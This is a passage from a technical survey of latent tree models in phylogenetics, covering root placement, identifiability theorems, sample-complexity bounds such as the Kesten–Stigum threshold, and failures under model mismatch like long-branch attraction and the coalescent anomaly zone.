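Changing the root reverses the direction of some edges but, by Bayes' rule, leaves the distribution unchanged. In a numerical example from Zwiernik and Smith's *Tree cumulants and the geometry of binary tree models* (2010), the root is in state 1 with probability 0.8. Its child is in state 1 with probability 0.8 if the root is, and 0.3 if not. The child is therefore in state 1 with probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.7$. If the child is made the root instead, the old root is in state 1 with probability $0.64/0.70=0.914$ if the child is, and $0.16/0.30=0.533$ if not. Both descriptions give the same joint probabilities for the two nodes, so the distribution over the rest of the tree also stays the same. The root can also lie in the middle of an edge, where it is another undetectable node with two neighbours.

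Not knowing where the root lies is a serious gap for biologists. The only unrooted tree for humans, chimpanzees and gorillas is a star, which does not show which two are most closely related. Humans and chimpanzees are sister species if the root lies on the gorilla edge, but chimpanzees and gorillas are sister species if it lies on the human edge.

The most common remedy is to add an outgroup, a species that biologists already know lies outside the group. Adding an orangutan turns the star into a quartet, and the root of the other three species is where the orangutan's edge joins. Biologists must know from other evidence that orangutans branched off first. A very distant outgroup can distort the rest of the tree, and a species chosen because it is very close may actually belong to the group. *The Effect of Nonreversibility on Inferring Rooted Phylogenies* notes that the tree of all life has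 no obvious outgroup.

Another remedy is a molecular clock, which in its strict form assumes that DNA changes at the same rate in every lineage. The root is then the one point equally far from all leaves. This assumption can conflict with the data. In the quartet of the previous section, whose leaf edges have correlations 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, no such point exists. Relaxed clocks let the rate vary, but they can place the root badly if the rate varies a lot.

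One can also restrict the transition matrices to a class that excludes the matrix of a reversed edge. The time-reversible models that most biologists use cannot do this, because they are the same in both directions. *Full Reconstruction of Non-Stationary Strand-Symmetric Models on Rooted Phylogenies* (Kaehler, 2016) proves that one restriction works if complementary bases have sufficiently different frequencies at every inner node. The restriction is that substitutions follow the same rules on both strands of the DNA, so that a change from A to G is as likely as the complementary change from T to C. Even pairs of species then determine the rooted tree. When base frequencies are in equilibrium, however, complementary bases are equally common and a reversed edge obeys the same symmetry. Kaehler gives two different equilibrium models with the same joint distribution for two species.

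Naser-Khdour, Minh and Lanfear (2021), in *Assessing Confidence in Root Placement on Phylogenies*, tested a different restriction, a single irreversible process of change for the whole tree. They took five groups of mammals with uncontroversial roots and removed all outside species (the outgroup). The method found the accepted root in all five groups from amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and in four from DNA. For bats, whose root is disputed, 65.5% of resampled amino-acid data sets supported one hypothesis and 23.2% its main rival, and a statistical test could reject neither. The accepted roots had to have strong support in trees rooted with an outgroup, so the experiment shows that the two methods agree, not that either is right. The researchers still recommend using a reliable outgroup where one exists.

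### The number of latent states

If latent variables may have any number of states, the data cannot establish that there is a hierarchy at all. The star from the first section, with $2^m$ states at its centre, reproduces every distribution over $m$ yes-or-no leaves. Each state fixes the values of all the leaves, so the leaves are trivially independent given the state. Zwiernik quotes a result that $2^{m-1}$ states are enough, which is 512 for ten leaves. The latent variable can encode just the first $m-1$ leaves, and the last leaf is then drawn from its conditional distribution given the others.

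Any leaf distribution that comes from a tree can also come from a star with a single latent variable. For example, the quartet 12|34 has two binary latent variables, which can be combined into one variable with the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11. All four leaves are independent given this variable, so a star with it at the centre has exactly the same leaf distribution. A fully branching binary tree with $m$ leaves collapses in the same way into a star with $2^{m-2}$ states. The distribution alone therefore never gives a reason to prefer a hierarchy over a flat list of types. The quartet has fewer parameters than the star, 11 against 19, but choosing it for that reason is a preference for simplicity.

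Any limit on a latent variable's number of states has to come from outside the data. In phylogenetics the limit is four, because extinct ancestors had the same four bases as living species. No comparable fact limits the latent variables behind survey answers. Zwiernik gives a weaker rule that excludes some models with more parameters than they need: a latent variable must have fewer states than the product of its neighbours' numbers of states divided by the largest of those numbers. A latent variable with three binary neighbours can therefore have at most three states. Every model that has no equivalent with fewer parameters satisfies the rule, but some models that satisfy it may still have such an equivalent.

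### Transition matrices from three leaves

Suppose now that the number of states is known. For Gaussian variables, correlations between pairs determine every edge up to sign. For discrete variables, pairs are not enough, and two binary stars show why. In the first, $H$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaves copy it with probabilities 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The leaves then have the same correlations as before, namely 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The second star has these probabilities, rounded to two digits:

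| | Leaf 1 is 1 | Leaf 2 is 1 | Leaf 3 is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If $H=1$ (probability 0.6) | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| If $H=0$ (probability 0.4) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Every pair of leaves has the same joint distribution in both stars, but the joint distribution of all three leaves differs. All three are 1 with probability 0.308 in the first star and 0.290 in the second.

Zwiernik and Smith give a formula that uses this difference. Let $\mu_{ij}$ be the covariance of leaves $i$ and $j$, and let $\mu_{123}$ be the average product of all three leaves' deviations from their means. If $p$ is the probability that $H=1$, then

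$$(1-2p)^2=\frac{\mu_{123}^2}{\mu_{123}^2+4\mu_{12}\mu_{13}\mu_{23}}.$$

In the first star, $\mu_{123}=0$, so $p=0.5$. In the second, $\mu_{123}=-0.017$, so $p=0.6$, or $p=0.4$ if the names of the states are swapped.

Chang's theorem extends this to any number of states. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, give a short derivation. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be leaves around a latent node $h$. Let $M^{ah}$ contain the probabilities of the states of $h$ given the state of $a$, and define $M^{hb}$ and $M^{ab}$ likewise. Fix one state $\gamma$ of leaf $c$. Let $M^{ab}_\gamma$ contain the probabilities that $c=\gamma$ and $b=j$, given $a=i$. Let $D_\gamma$ be the diagonal matrix of the probabilities that $c=\gamma$, given each state of $h$. Conditional independence gives

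$$M^{ab}=M^{ah}M^{hb},\qquad M^{ab}_\gamma=M^{ah}D_\gamma M^{hb}.$$

If the matrices are invertible, $M^{hb}$ cancels:

$$M^{ab}_\gamma\,(M^{ab})^{-1}=M^{ah}\,D_\gamma\,(M^{ah})^{-1}.$$

The left side involves only leaves. The right side is an eigenvalue decomposition, so the eigenvalues are the entries of $D_\gamma$ and the eigenvectors are the columns of $M^{ah}$ up to scale. The scale follows because each row of $M^{ah}$ sums to 1. In the first star, with $\gamma=1$, the left side is

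$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1925&0.0675\\-0.0675&0.8075\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.8, the probabilities that leaf 3 is 1 when $H$ is 0 and 1. Its eigenvectors are proportional to $(9,1)$ and $(1,9)$. Scaling them so that the rows sum to 1 gives the columns $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$, which are the correct probabilities for leaf 1.

The eigenvalues must be distinct, because otherwise the eigenvectors are not unique. If two latent states give $c=\gamma$ with equal probability, a random weighting of all the states of $c$ can replace the single state $\gamma$. In a larger tree, any three leaves whose paths meet at an inner node form a star centered at that node. For an edge from $w$ to $w'$, two stars that share leaf $a$ give $M^{aw}$ and $M^{aw'}$, and then $M^{ww'}=(M^{aw})^{-1}M^{aw'}$.

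The order of the eigenvectors is arbitrary, so label swapping arises again. Chang removed this ambiguity by assuming a condition that singles out one order of the rows, for instance that no change is the most likely outcome on every edge. Mossel and Roch consider this assumption strong and unnatural. Their algorithm instead chooses labels arbitrarily and keeps them consistent across edges that share a node.

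### More latent states than observed ones

Chang's method requires leaves with as many states as the latent variable. It therefore doesn't apply when a doctor wants to distinguish several diseases by yes-or-no symptoms, since each symptom has only two states. Kruskal's theorem, which Allman and colleagues apply to many latent variable models, covers some of these cases.

Two leaves are again too few to determine the parameters. Their joint table is a product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and $AB=(AC)(C^{-1}B)$ for any invertible $C$. Many choices of $C$ keep all entries valid as probabilities. With a third leaf, the same factors must fit a three-dimensional table, which generally rules out these alternatives.

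To state the theorem, write for each leaf $j$ a matrix with one row per latent state, containing the leaf's distribution in that state. Its Kruskal rank $I_j$ is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. If the latent variable has $r$ states, all with positive probability, and

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2,$$

then the distribution of the three leaves determines all parameters up to the names of the states. Since every set of rows counts, two equal rows reduce the Kruskal rank to 1, even if all the others are independent.

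For typical parameters, $I_j$ is the smaller of $r$ and the number of states of leaf $j$. With three DNA leaves and a four-state ancestor, the $I_j$ sum to 12, which exceeds the required minimum of 10. With three binary leaves, they sum to 6, which satisfies the condition for two latent states but not for three.

With more than three leaves, one can divide them into three groups and treat each group as a single variable. Goodman's example from the first section, which has three latent classes and four binary variables, still fails the condition. The best grouping puts two variables in one group and one in each of the others, which gives $3+2+2=7$, but the condition requires 8. A fifth binary variable allows groups of two, two and one, which gives $3+3+2=8$. In general, with $r$ latent classes, $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ binary variables are enough for typical parameters.

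Bundling also works for hidden Markov models, in which a latent state changes over time and produces one observation at each step. With ten latent states, Allman and colleagues' theorem requires 19 consecutive observations if each observation is binary, but only 5 if each has four possible values. These results assume that the number of latent states is known.

### Vanishing correlations

The exceptional parameters in Gaussian and binary trees are those at which some correlations between leaves are zero. In the three-leaf star, suppose leaf 1 is uncorrelated with the other two leaves, which have a correlation of 0.42 with each other. Then $\rho_1=0$, and the only other condition is $\rho_2\rho_3=0.42$, which infinitely many pairs $(\rho_2,\rho_3)$ satisfy, including (0.7, 0.6) and (0.42, 1). If all three correlations are zero, at least two of the $\rho_i$ must be zero and the third can take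 any value. The solutions then form three line segments that cross at the origin.

If only one pair of leaves in a binary star is correlated, the solutions form a two-dimensional surface, because the probabilities of the latent states are also free. If no pair is correlated, $H$ might not vary at all. Zwiernik and Smith prove that a fully branching binary tree has finitely many solutions exactly when every pair of leaves has a nonzero covariance. With $k$ latent variables, there are then $2^k$ solutions, which differ only in how the latent states are labeled.

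Parameters can be hard to estimate when correlations are small but not zero. Suppose the true values are $\rho_1=0.05$, $\rho_2=0.7$ and $\rho_3=0.6$. The leaves then have correlations $\rho_{12}=0.035$, $\rho_{13}=0.03$ and $\rho_{23}=0.42$, and the formula $\rho_2^2=\rho_{12}\rho_{23}/\rho_{13}$ gives the correct $\rho_2=0.7$. But measuring $\rho_{13}$ as 0.02 changes the result to 0.86. In the original star, where $\rho_1=0.8$, the same error of 0.01 changes the result only from 0.70 to 0.71. The parameters are identifiable in both stars, but estimating them in the weakly connected one requires far more precise measurements of the correlations.

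### The value of a latent variable in one case

As with the ancestor in the first section, the value of $H$ in a particular case stays uncertain even when all parameters are known. For a Gaussian star, the share of the variance of $H$ that remains after one observes all leaves is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_i \rho_i^2/(1-\rho_i^2)}.$$

For correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, this is 23%.

Adding leaves reduces this share by an amount that depends on where they attach. Suppose the three neighbours of $H$ are themselves latent, with the same correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and each has thousands of observed descendants. Given the neighbours, the descendants are independent of $H$. Even if they determine the neighbours' values exactly, at least 23% of the variance of $H$ remains unexplained, however many descendants there are. Ten new leaves attached directly to $H$, each with a correlation of 0.8, would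 reduce the share to 4.5%. For the same reason, a biologist who wants to know an ancestor's DNA gains most from species whose lineages separated close to that ancestor. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for consistent root reconstruction in Markov models* (2017) studies when the leaves of an evolutionary tree suffice to recover the state of the common ancestor at its root.

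## How many observations are needed

The methods above always find the right tree when the distances are exact. In practice, a biologist has to estimate the distances from a limited number of DNA positions, each of which counts as one observation. Sample complexity describes how fast the number of independent observations, $k$, must grow with the number of leaves, $n$.

### A lower limit from counting

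There are $(2n-5)!!=(2n-5)(2n-7)\cdots3\cdot1$ fully branching trees with $n$ labelled leaves. With $k$ yes-or-no observations per leaf, there are $2^{nk}$ possible data sets. A method that assigns one tree to each data set cannot return more trees than there are data sets, so it can recover every tree only if

$$(2n-5)!!\le 2^{nk},\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ge\frac{\log_2\,(2n-5)!!}{n}.$$

The number of trees on $n$ species grows as $2^{\Theta(n\log n)}$, where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors", so the number of observations must grow at least in proportion to $\log n$. This bound is only 3 positions for ten species, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. *A Few Logs Suffice to Build (Almost) All Trees (I)* (Erdős, Steel and colleagues, 1999) proves that it holds for any model of how the data arise. It also applies to methods that make random choices, as long as they find each tree with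 probability above one half.

Steel, Székely and Mossel (2008) prove in *Phylogenetic Information Complexity* that checking a proposed tree, like finding one, takes at least order $\log n$ observations in models with finitely many states. In a model of rare genomic events with infinitely many possible states, a fixed number of observations is enough to check a tree of any size, but finding the tree still takes order $\log n$.

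Some methods need far more data than the counting bound. Maximum compatibility chooses the tree whose splits match the most positions. It can succeed only if each of the $n-3$ inner splits of the true tree appears in at least one position. This takes on the order of $n\log n$ positions, for the same reason that collecting a full set of cards from random packets takes many more packets than there are cards. For a thousand species, the lower bound of Erdős and colleagues is about 5,900 positions.

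### Short edges and long paths

Most of the theory uses the CFN model, a two-state model that Cavender, Farris and Neyman proposed separately in the 1970s. The root has state $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each edge $e$ flips the state with probability $p_e$ between 0 and ½. The correlation between the states at the two ends of an edge is $\theta_e=1-2p_e$, and correlations multiply along paths as before. In physics, this distribution is known as the Ising model of magnetism on a tree.

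A correlation $\rho$ estimated from $k$ observations has a standard error of $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/k}$. Short inner edges are therefore hard to detect. If an inner edge flips the state with a small probability $f$, the sums in the quartet test differ by only about $4f$. The measurement error must be smaller than that, so $k$ must be of order $1/f^2$.

Long paths are hard to measure because the distance is the negative logarithm of the correlation. With 10,000 observations, a correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.223 with a standard error of 0.0075. For a correlation of 0.02, the standard error of the correlation itself is 0.01, so measured values commonly fall between 0.01 and 0.03, which correspond to distances of 4.6 and 3.5. This is too imprecise to detect an inner edge of length 0.2.

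Erdős and colleagues therefore designed a method that ignores long distances. Each inner edge has four subtrees around it, and the nearest leaves, one from each subtree, form a short quartet. These $n-3$ quartets determine all the others through simple rules. For example, 12|34 and 12|35 imply 12|45. Because the short quartets are not known in advance, the method uses all quartets whose leaves differ by less than some cutoff. If the cutoff is too low, the quartets do not determine a tree, and if it is too high, some quartets are wrong and contradict the rest, so the method searches for a cutoff in between.

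The number of observations it needs depends on the depth of the tree. To find the depth, remove an inner edge and count the steps from each of its ends to the nearest leaf on that side. The depth is the largest such count over all inner edges. If all flip probabilities lie between $f$ and $g$, with $0<f\le g<\tfrac12$, the method finds the tree with high probability from

$$k=\frac{c\,\log n}{\left(1-\sqrt{1-2f}\right)^2(1-2g)^{4\,\mathrm{depth}+6}}$$

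observations, where $c$ is a constant. The first factor in the denominator is the cost of short edges and is about $f^2$ for small $f$. The second is the cost of long paths.

The depth is at most $\log_2 n$, because a subtree whose nearest leaf is $d$ steps away has at least $2^d$ leaves. The second factor therefore grows at most as a power of $n$, with an exponent of 1.3 for $g=0.1$ and 5.3 for $g=0.3$. So if the edge lengths are bounded, polynomially many observations are always enough. In a caterpillar, a chain of latent nodes with leaves attached all along it, the depth is 1 and order $\log n$ observations are enough. Under two standard distributions, the depth of almost all random trees grows only as $\log\log n$, so a power of $\log n$ is enough for them.

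A consistent method that relies on long distances can need far more observations. Roch and Sly (2015), in *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference*, cite a 2006 proof that neighbour-joining can require exponentially many observations, no matter how short the longest edge is.

### Estimating the ancestors

Depth is a problem only because the data come from the leaves. If the ancestors' DNA were also available, a biologist could rebuild the tree from short distances alone. In 2001, Steel conjectured that estimates of the ancestral states can replace this missing DNA. Order $\log n$ observations should then suffice under the CFN model whenever the leaves carry usable information about arbitrarily deep ancestors.

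To see when they do, take a balanced tree with $m$ levels and $2^m$ leaves, and let every edge have the same correlation $\theta$. One leaf has a correlation of only $\theta^m$ with the root, but there are many leaves to combine. Let $\sigma_x$ be the state of leaf $x$ and define

$$S=\frac{1}{(2\theta)^m}\sum_x\sigma_x.$$

Given the root's state, the average of $S$ equals that state. Its precision depends on $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$. For any leaf, there are $2^{j-1}$ other leaves whose closest common ancestor with it is $j$ levels up, and their correlation with it is $\theta^{2j}$. Writing $a=2\theta^2$, this gives

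$$\mathbb{E}[S^2]=\frac{2^m\left(1+\sum_{j=1}^m2^{j-1}\theta^{2j}\right)}{(2\theta)^{2m}}=a^{-m}+\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}a^{-i}.$$

If $a>1$, this stays bounded and approaches $a/(2a-2)$ as the tree gets deeper. If $a<1$, it grows exponentially with $m$. The correlation between $S$ and the root is $1/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}$:

| Flip probability per edge | Levels | Correlation of one leaf with the root | Correlation of $S$ with the root |
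|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.107 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.012 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |

Each new level doubles the number of leaves but multiplies the squared correlation of each leaf with the root by $\theta^2$. The two effects balance at $2\theta^2=1$, which corresponds to a flip probability of

$$p^*=\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)=\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt8}\approx0.146.$$

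This is the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Peres and Roch (2009) point out in *Reconstruction on Trees* that if edges flip more often than this, the sum, suitably rescaled, approaches the same bell curve whichever state the root had. In the CFN model, no other way of combining the leaves avoids this loss of information about the root. Mossel, Roch and Sly (2010) note in *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches* that some models with more states behave differently.

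### The proof of Steel's conjecture

Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch, in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, turn this into a method for building trees. They use recursive majority instead of the plain sum, because edges in real trees differ in length and an unweighted vote of all leaves can then be arbitrarily inaccurate. Recursive majority divides the tree into blocks of a few levels each. In the lowest blocks, it assigns each top node the majority state of the leaves below it. These estimates become the leaves of the next blocks. If all flip probabilities stay below some bound under $p^*$, one can choose the height of the blocks so that errors do not accumulate. Whenever the estimates that enter a block are wrong with probability at most some $q<\tfrac12$, so is the estimate for its top node.

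The method builds the tree from the leaves inwards:

1. It measures short distances between leaves and joins close ones into small subtrees.
2. It estimates the sequence of states at the root of each subtree by recursive majority.
3. It measures distances between these roots from their estimated sequences and joins subtrees that are close.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until only one tree is left.

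The estimated sequences contain errors at an unknown rate, which makes the roots seem farther apart than they are. The errors act like an extra edge attached to each root, so they cancel in the quartet formula for an inner edge, just as the leaf edges do. The cancellation requires the errors at the four nodes to be independent given the true states, so the subtrees used to estimate those states must not overlap. On unbalanced trees, the method sometimes joins two subtrees before finishing a third that branches off between them, and it must detect and undo such mistakes.

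The method uses only distances that stay short however large the tree is, so order $\log n$ observations suffice, which matches the counting bound up to a constant factor. Mossel had proved the conjecture for balanced trees in 2004. He also proved that if all flip probabilities exceed $p^*$, recovering a balanced tree takes at least $n^{\alpha}$ observations for some $\alpha>0$. With fewer observations, the leaves are almost independent of how the branches near the root connect. A caterpillar, however, needs only order $\log n$ observations on either side of $p^*$, by the result of Erdős and colleagues.

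The proof for general trees requires discretised edge lengths, which are all multiples of some fixed $\Delta$. The number of observations then grows as $\log n/\min(\Delta^2,f^2)$, where $f$ is now the shortest edge length. Discretisation lets the method round each estimated distance to its exact value, so it takes the same steps as it would with perfect data. The estimates of ancestors therefore only have to be reliable for the polynomially many subtrees that occur in those steps. Without rounding, the choice of subtrees depends on the same data used to estimate the ancestors, and the method could choose from more than polynomially many. Daskalakis and colleagues conjecture that the assumption is unnecessary, and Mossel's theorem for balanced trees does not need it.

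### More states and other methods

In the simplest DNA model, all changes between the four bases are equally likely. The condition $2\theta^2>1$ then allows a substitution probability of up to 22% per edge. Roch and Sly left open whether this is the exact limit for four states.

In a symmetric model, each edge copies the parent's state with probability $\theta$ and otherwise draws a new state at random. When there are many states, a new draw rarely matches another node by accident, so agreement among distant leaves is strong evidence of copying. Copies of the root's state can survive down to the leaves if a node passes its state to more than one of its two children on average, which requires only $2\theta>1$. Mossel and colleagues prove that order $\log n$ observations then suffice on balanced trees if the number of states is large enough. They also prove that, for time-reversible models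 in general, the number of observations must grow polynomially in $n$ once edges are too long for any method to estimate deep ancestors.

Many researchers suspected that methods based on distances would need more data, because they use only pairs of leaves. Roch (2009), in *Sequence-Length Requirement of Distance-Based Phylogeny Reconstruction*, shows that pairs contain more information than it seems. Take two latent nodes $u$ and $v$, and multiply the sum over the leaves below $u$ by the sum over the leaves below $v$:

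$$\Big(\sum_{x\text{ below }u}\sigma_x\Big)\Big(\sum_{y\text{ below }v}\sigma_y\Big)=\sum_{x,y}\sigma_x\sigma_y.$$

Averaged over all observations, the right side contains only correlations between pairs of leaves. Averaging many long distances therefore has the same effect as estimating the two ancestors, even though each distance alone is unreliable. The method in the 2009 paper requires discretised edges and a number of observations that is a power of $\log n$. Roch later reduced this number to order $\log n$.

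Biologists mostly use maximum likelihood, which selects the tree and edge lengths that make the data most probable. Before Roch and Sly's paper, the best known bound on the number of observations this requires was exponential in $n$. They prove that a polynomial number suffices in general, and that order $\log n$ observations suffice below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, again with discretised edge lengths. The main step of the proof shows that the more two trees differ, the more their leaf distributions differ, so each of the many trees very unlike the true one is easy to rule out.

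*Bounds on the sequence length sufficient to reconstruct binary level-1 phylogenetic networks* (2025) extends the theory from trees to networks, in which lineages can merge as well as split. *Likelihood landscape of binary latent model on a tree* (2025) and *Sample Complexity of Branch-length Estimation by Maximum Likelihood* (2025) extend the theory to estimating edge parameters by maximum likelihood.

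### Enough data but too much computation

Data can be enough to determine a tree even when no known algorithm can find it in reasonable time. Finding the maximum-likelihood tree is NP-hard, and Roch proves in *A Short Proof that Phylogenetic Tree Reconstruction by Maximum Likelihood is Hard* that approximating the best log-likelihood within some constant ratio is also NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, no polynomial-time algorithm can do either for every data set.

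Such results concern the worst case. If there are enough data from a tree with sufficiently short edges of discretised length, the maximum-likelihood tree is very probably the true one, and the methods based on ancestral estimates find it in polynomial time. Roch and Sly suggest that this may help explain why the search programs biologists use work so well. *Small Maximum Likelihood on Fixed Cavender-Farris-Neyman Trees* (2026) presents an approximation scheme for the easier problem in which the tree is already known.

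Mossel and Roch identify an obstacle that remains even if the data do come from the model, based on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Someone secretly chooses a subset of $n$ bits. Each example consists of $n$ random bits and an answer to whether the number of ones in the subset is odd or even, but the answer is wrong with some fixed probability, say 10%. The correct subset agrees with about 90% of the answers and every other subset with about 50%. There are $2^n$ subsets, so a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough to single out the correct one. But testing all the subsets takes exponential time, and a standard conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the puzzle.

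A hidden Markov model can generate these examples with four latent states, which record the current bit and whether the count so far is odd or even. Only the count's parity affects what comes next, so each transition matrix has two pairs of equal rows and its determinant is 0. An efficient algorithm for learning all such models would therefore solve the parity puzzle. No method that uses only a few variables at a time can succeed here, because the dependence appears only when the answer and every bit of the subset are considered together.

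Mossel and Roch give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning a tree and transition matrices that closely reproduce the distribution of the leaves. It requires that the state probabilities not be too close to 0 and that the determinants of the transition matrices not be too close to 0, 1 or −1. The obstacle does not arise in two-state models, because there a determinant of 0 means that the two variables the matrix connects are independent.

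### Good predictions from the wrong tree

All these bounds are for recovering the exact topology. Bresler and Karzand (2016), in *Learning a Tree-Structured Ising Model in Order to Make Predictions*, ask how much data one needs if the aim is only to predict some variables from others. They use the CFN model but assume that every node is observed. Let $w$ be the weakest and $s$ the strongest correlation on any edge, in absolute value. Up to constant factors, the numbers of observations are

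$$k_{\text{tree}}\approx\frac{\log n}{w^2(1-s)},\qquad k_{\text{prediction}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{1}{1-s},\frac{1}{\eta^2}\Big)\log n.$$

The first number is necessary and sufficient for recovering the tree. The second number, which does not depend on $w$, is enough to learn the joint distribution of every pair of variables to within $\eta$ in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event). Very weak edges can therefore make the tree impossible to recover in practice without making prediction any harder.

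Their example is a chain $X_1$–$X_2$–$X_3$ whose edges have correlations 0.1 and 0.9, so $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.09. Attaching $X_1$ to the correct neighbour requires distinguishing 0.1 from 0.09, which takes about 8,000 observations for a gap of two standard errors. With a few hundred, the Chow–Liu algorithm often attaches $X_1$ to $X_3$ instead. This wrong tree implies a correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ of $0.09\times0.9=0.081$. When $X_2=+1$, the wrong tree predicts $X_1=+1$ with probability 0.54, close to the true 0.55. An algorithm that leaves out uncertain edges would predict 0.50, so avoiding false edges can make predictions worse.

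Daskalakis and Pan (2020), in *Sample-Optimal and Efficient Learning of Tree Ising models*, prove a similar result for the joint distribution of all $n$ variables. On the order of $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ observations are enough to learn it to within $\varepsilon$, with no condition on edge strength, although the learned tree may be wrong.

The same thing can happen with latent variables. In the quartet 12|34 with a correlation of 0.7 on each leaf edge and 0.98 on the inner edge, siblings have a correlation of 0.49 and other pairs 0.48. A star with the same leaf edges predicts 0.49 for every pair, so the inner edge, which is the whole hierarchy in this model, barely improves the predictions. With 1,000 observations, each measured correlation has a standard error of 0.028, almost three times the 0.01 difference.

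Makarychev (2026), in *Optimal Phylogenetic Reconstruction from Sampled Quartets*, finds an even larger gap when each observation is the topology of a randomly chosen quartet, possibly with errors. A number of quartets proportional to $n$ is enough to build a tree that predicts most of the others correctly, but recovering the exact tree takes order $n^3$. This is because two trees can be identical except in how they group three neighbouring leaves, and then only $n-3$ of the roughly $n^4/24$ quartets distinguish them. With 100 leaves, one would have to draw about 40,000 quartets on average to find one of these.

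Good predictions support a particular part of a model's structure only to the extent that changing that part would make the predictions worse. In Bresler and Karzand's setting, the Chow–Liu algorithm recovers all sufficiently strong edges with high probability, so any edges it misses are probably weak. This guarantee holds only if the true distribution comes from a tree of the assumed class.

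## What happens when the assumed model is wrong

No real data set comes from exactly the model that a biologist fits to it, and this mismatch can cause two problems. A method may converge to the wrong tree even though fitting a better model to the same data would recover the right one. Or two different structures may produce exactly the same data, so that only other kinds of data or outside knowledge can distinguish them. Both problems can occur with as few as four leaves.

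### Long-branch attraction

Maximum parsimony chooses the tree that needs the fewest changes of state to explain the data. It has no explicit model of how often states change, but in effect it treats changes as rare. Felsenstein showed in 1978 that this can make it inconsistent even with only four species. An example is the quartet 12|34 under the CFN model. The edges at leaves 1 and 3 are long and flip the state with probability $p$. The edges at leaves 2 and 4 and the inner edge are short and flip it with probability $q$.

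With four leaves, parsimony learns only from positions at which two leaves have one state and two have the other. If leaf 1 agrees with leaf 2, and leaf 3 with leaf 4, the tree 12|34 needs one change and the other two trees need two. At all other positions the three trees do equally well. Parsimony therefore returns the pairing that occurs most often. Write $P_{13|24}$ for the probability that the leaves pair up as 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and $P_{12|34}$ for the correct pairing. Then

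$$P_{13|24}-P_{12|34}=\tfrac14(\rho_{13}+\rho_{24}-\rho_{12}-\rho_{34}),$$

which is positive exactly when $p^2>q(1-q)$. Roughly speaking, the correct pairing arises from one change on the inner edge, with probability about $q$, and the wrong one from a change on each of the two long edges, with probability about $p^2$.

For $p=0.4$ and $q=0.1$, the condition holds because 0.16 exceeds 0.09. The wrong pairing then occurs at 12.4% of positions and the correct one at 6.8%. Parsimony finds the right tree in a little under 10% of data sets with 100 positions, and in fewer than one in 10,000 with 1,000 positions. More data therefore makes the error more likely. Biologists call it long-branch attraction because parsimony groups the two long edges.

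The quartet test still finds the right tree from the same data, as it did in the earlier example with unequal edges, because the product of correlations is 0.0256 for the correct pairing and 0.0164 for each of the others. Parsimony is harder to repair. Galla, Wicke and Fischer (2017), in *Statistical inconsistency of Maximum Parsimony for k-tuple-site data*, studied a version that treats blocks of $k$ positions as single observations. With four species, this version fails in exactly the same cases as ordinary parsimony. With five, the cases differ, but the block version is still inconsistent.

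### Gene trees that differ from the species tree

Different genes in the same genome can have different family trees. Population geneticists describe this with the coalescent, a model that follows copies of a gene backwards in time until they merge in a common ancestor. Time is measured in coalescent units, the number of generations divided by the number of gene copies in the population, so two copies in the same population merge at a rate of 1 per unit.

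Suppose species A and B are sisters, C is more distant, and the population ancestral to A and B alone lasted for $t$ units. The copies from A and B fail to merge in that population with probability $e^{-t}$. All three copies then enter an older population, where each of the three pairs is equally likely to merge first. *Multispecies coalescent and its applications to infer species phylogenies* derives the probabilities in this way, and the result is

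$$P(\text{gene tree matches})=1-\tfrac23e^{-t},\qquad P(\text{each other tree})=\tfrac13e^{-t}.$$

For $t=0.5$, which is 10,000 generations in a population of 10,000 individuals with two copies of each gene, 59.6% of genes match the species tree and 20.2% match each of the other two possible trees. The matching tree is the most common however short $t$ is, so with three species one can infer the species tree by choosing the most common gene tree.

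With four species, the vote can give the wrong tree. Degnan and Rosenberg (2006), in *Discordance of Species Trees with Their Most Likely Gene Trees*, consider the species tree (((AB)C)D), in which C and then D attach to the pair AB. If its inner branches are very short, all four gene copies usually reach the population at the root without merging. They can then merge in 18 equally likely sequences, because there are six choices for the first pair and three for the second. The gene tree (((AB)C)D), which matches the species tree, arises from only one. The balanced tree ((AB)(CD)) arises from two, because either of its pairs can merge first, and is therefore twice as likely.

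Let $x$ be the length of the deeper inner branch and $y$ that of the shallower one. At $x=y=0.1$, 12.8% of genes have the tree ((AB)(CD)) and only 10.4% match the species tree. Degnan and Rosenberg use the term "anomaly zone" for the set of branch lengths at which some other gene tree is more common than the matching one. For this species tree, the zone is limited to $x$ below about 0.27, but it extends to arbitrarily large $y$ as $x$ approaches zero.

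Balanced species trees with four species have no anomaly zone, but every species tree with five or more species has one. For five species, the proof puts a long branch above two sister species, so that their gene copies almost always merge first and act as a single copy. The tree then behaves like the unbalanced four-species tree (((AB)C)D). In the anomaly zone, choosing the most common gene tree converges to the wrong species tree as the number of genes grows, even if every gene tree is known without error.

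### Joining all genes into one data set

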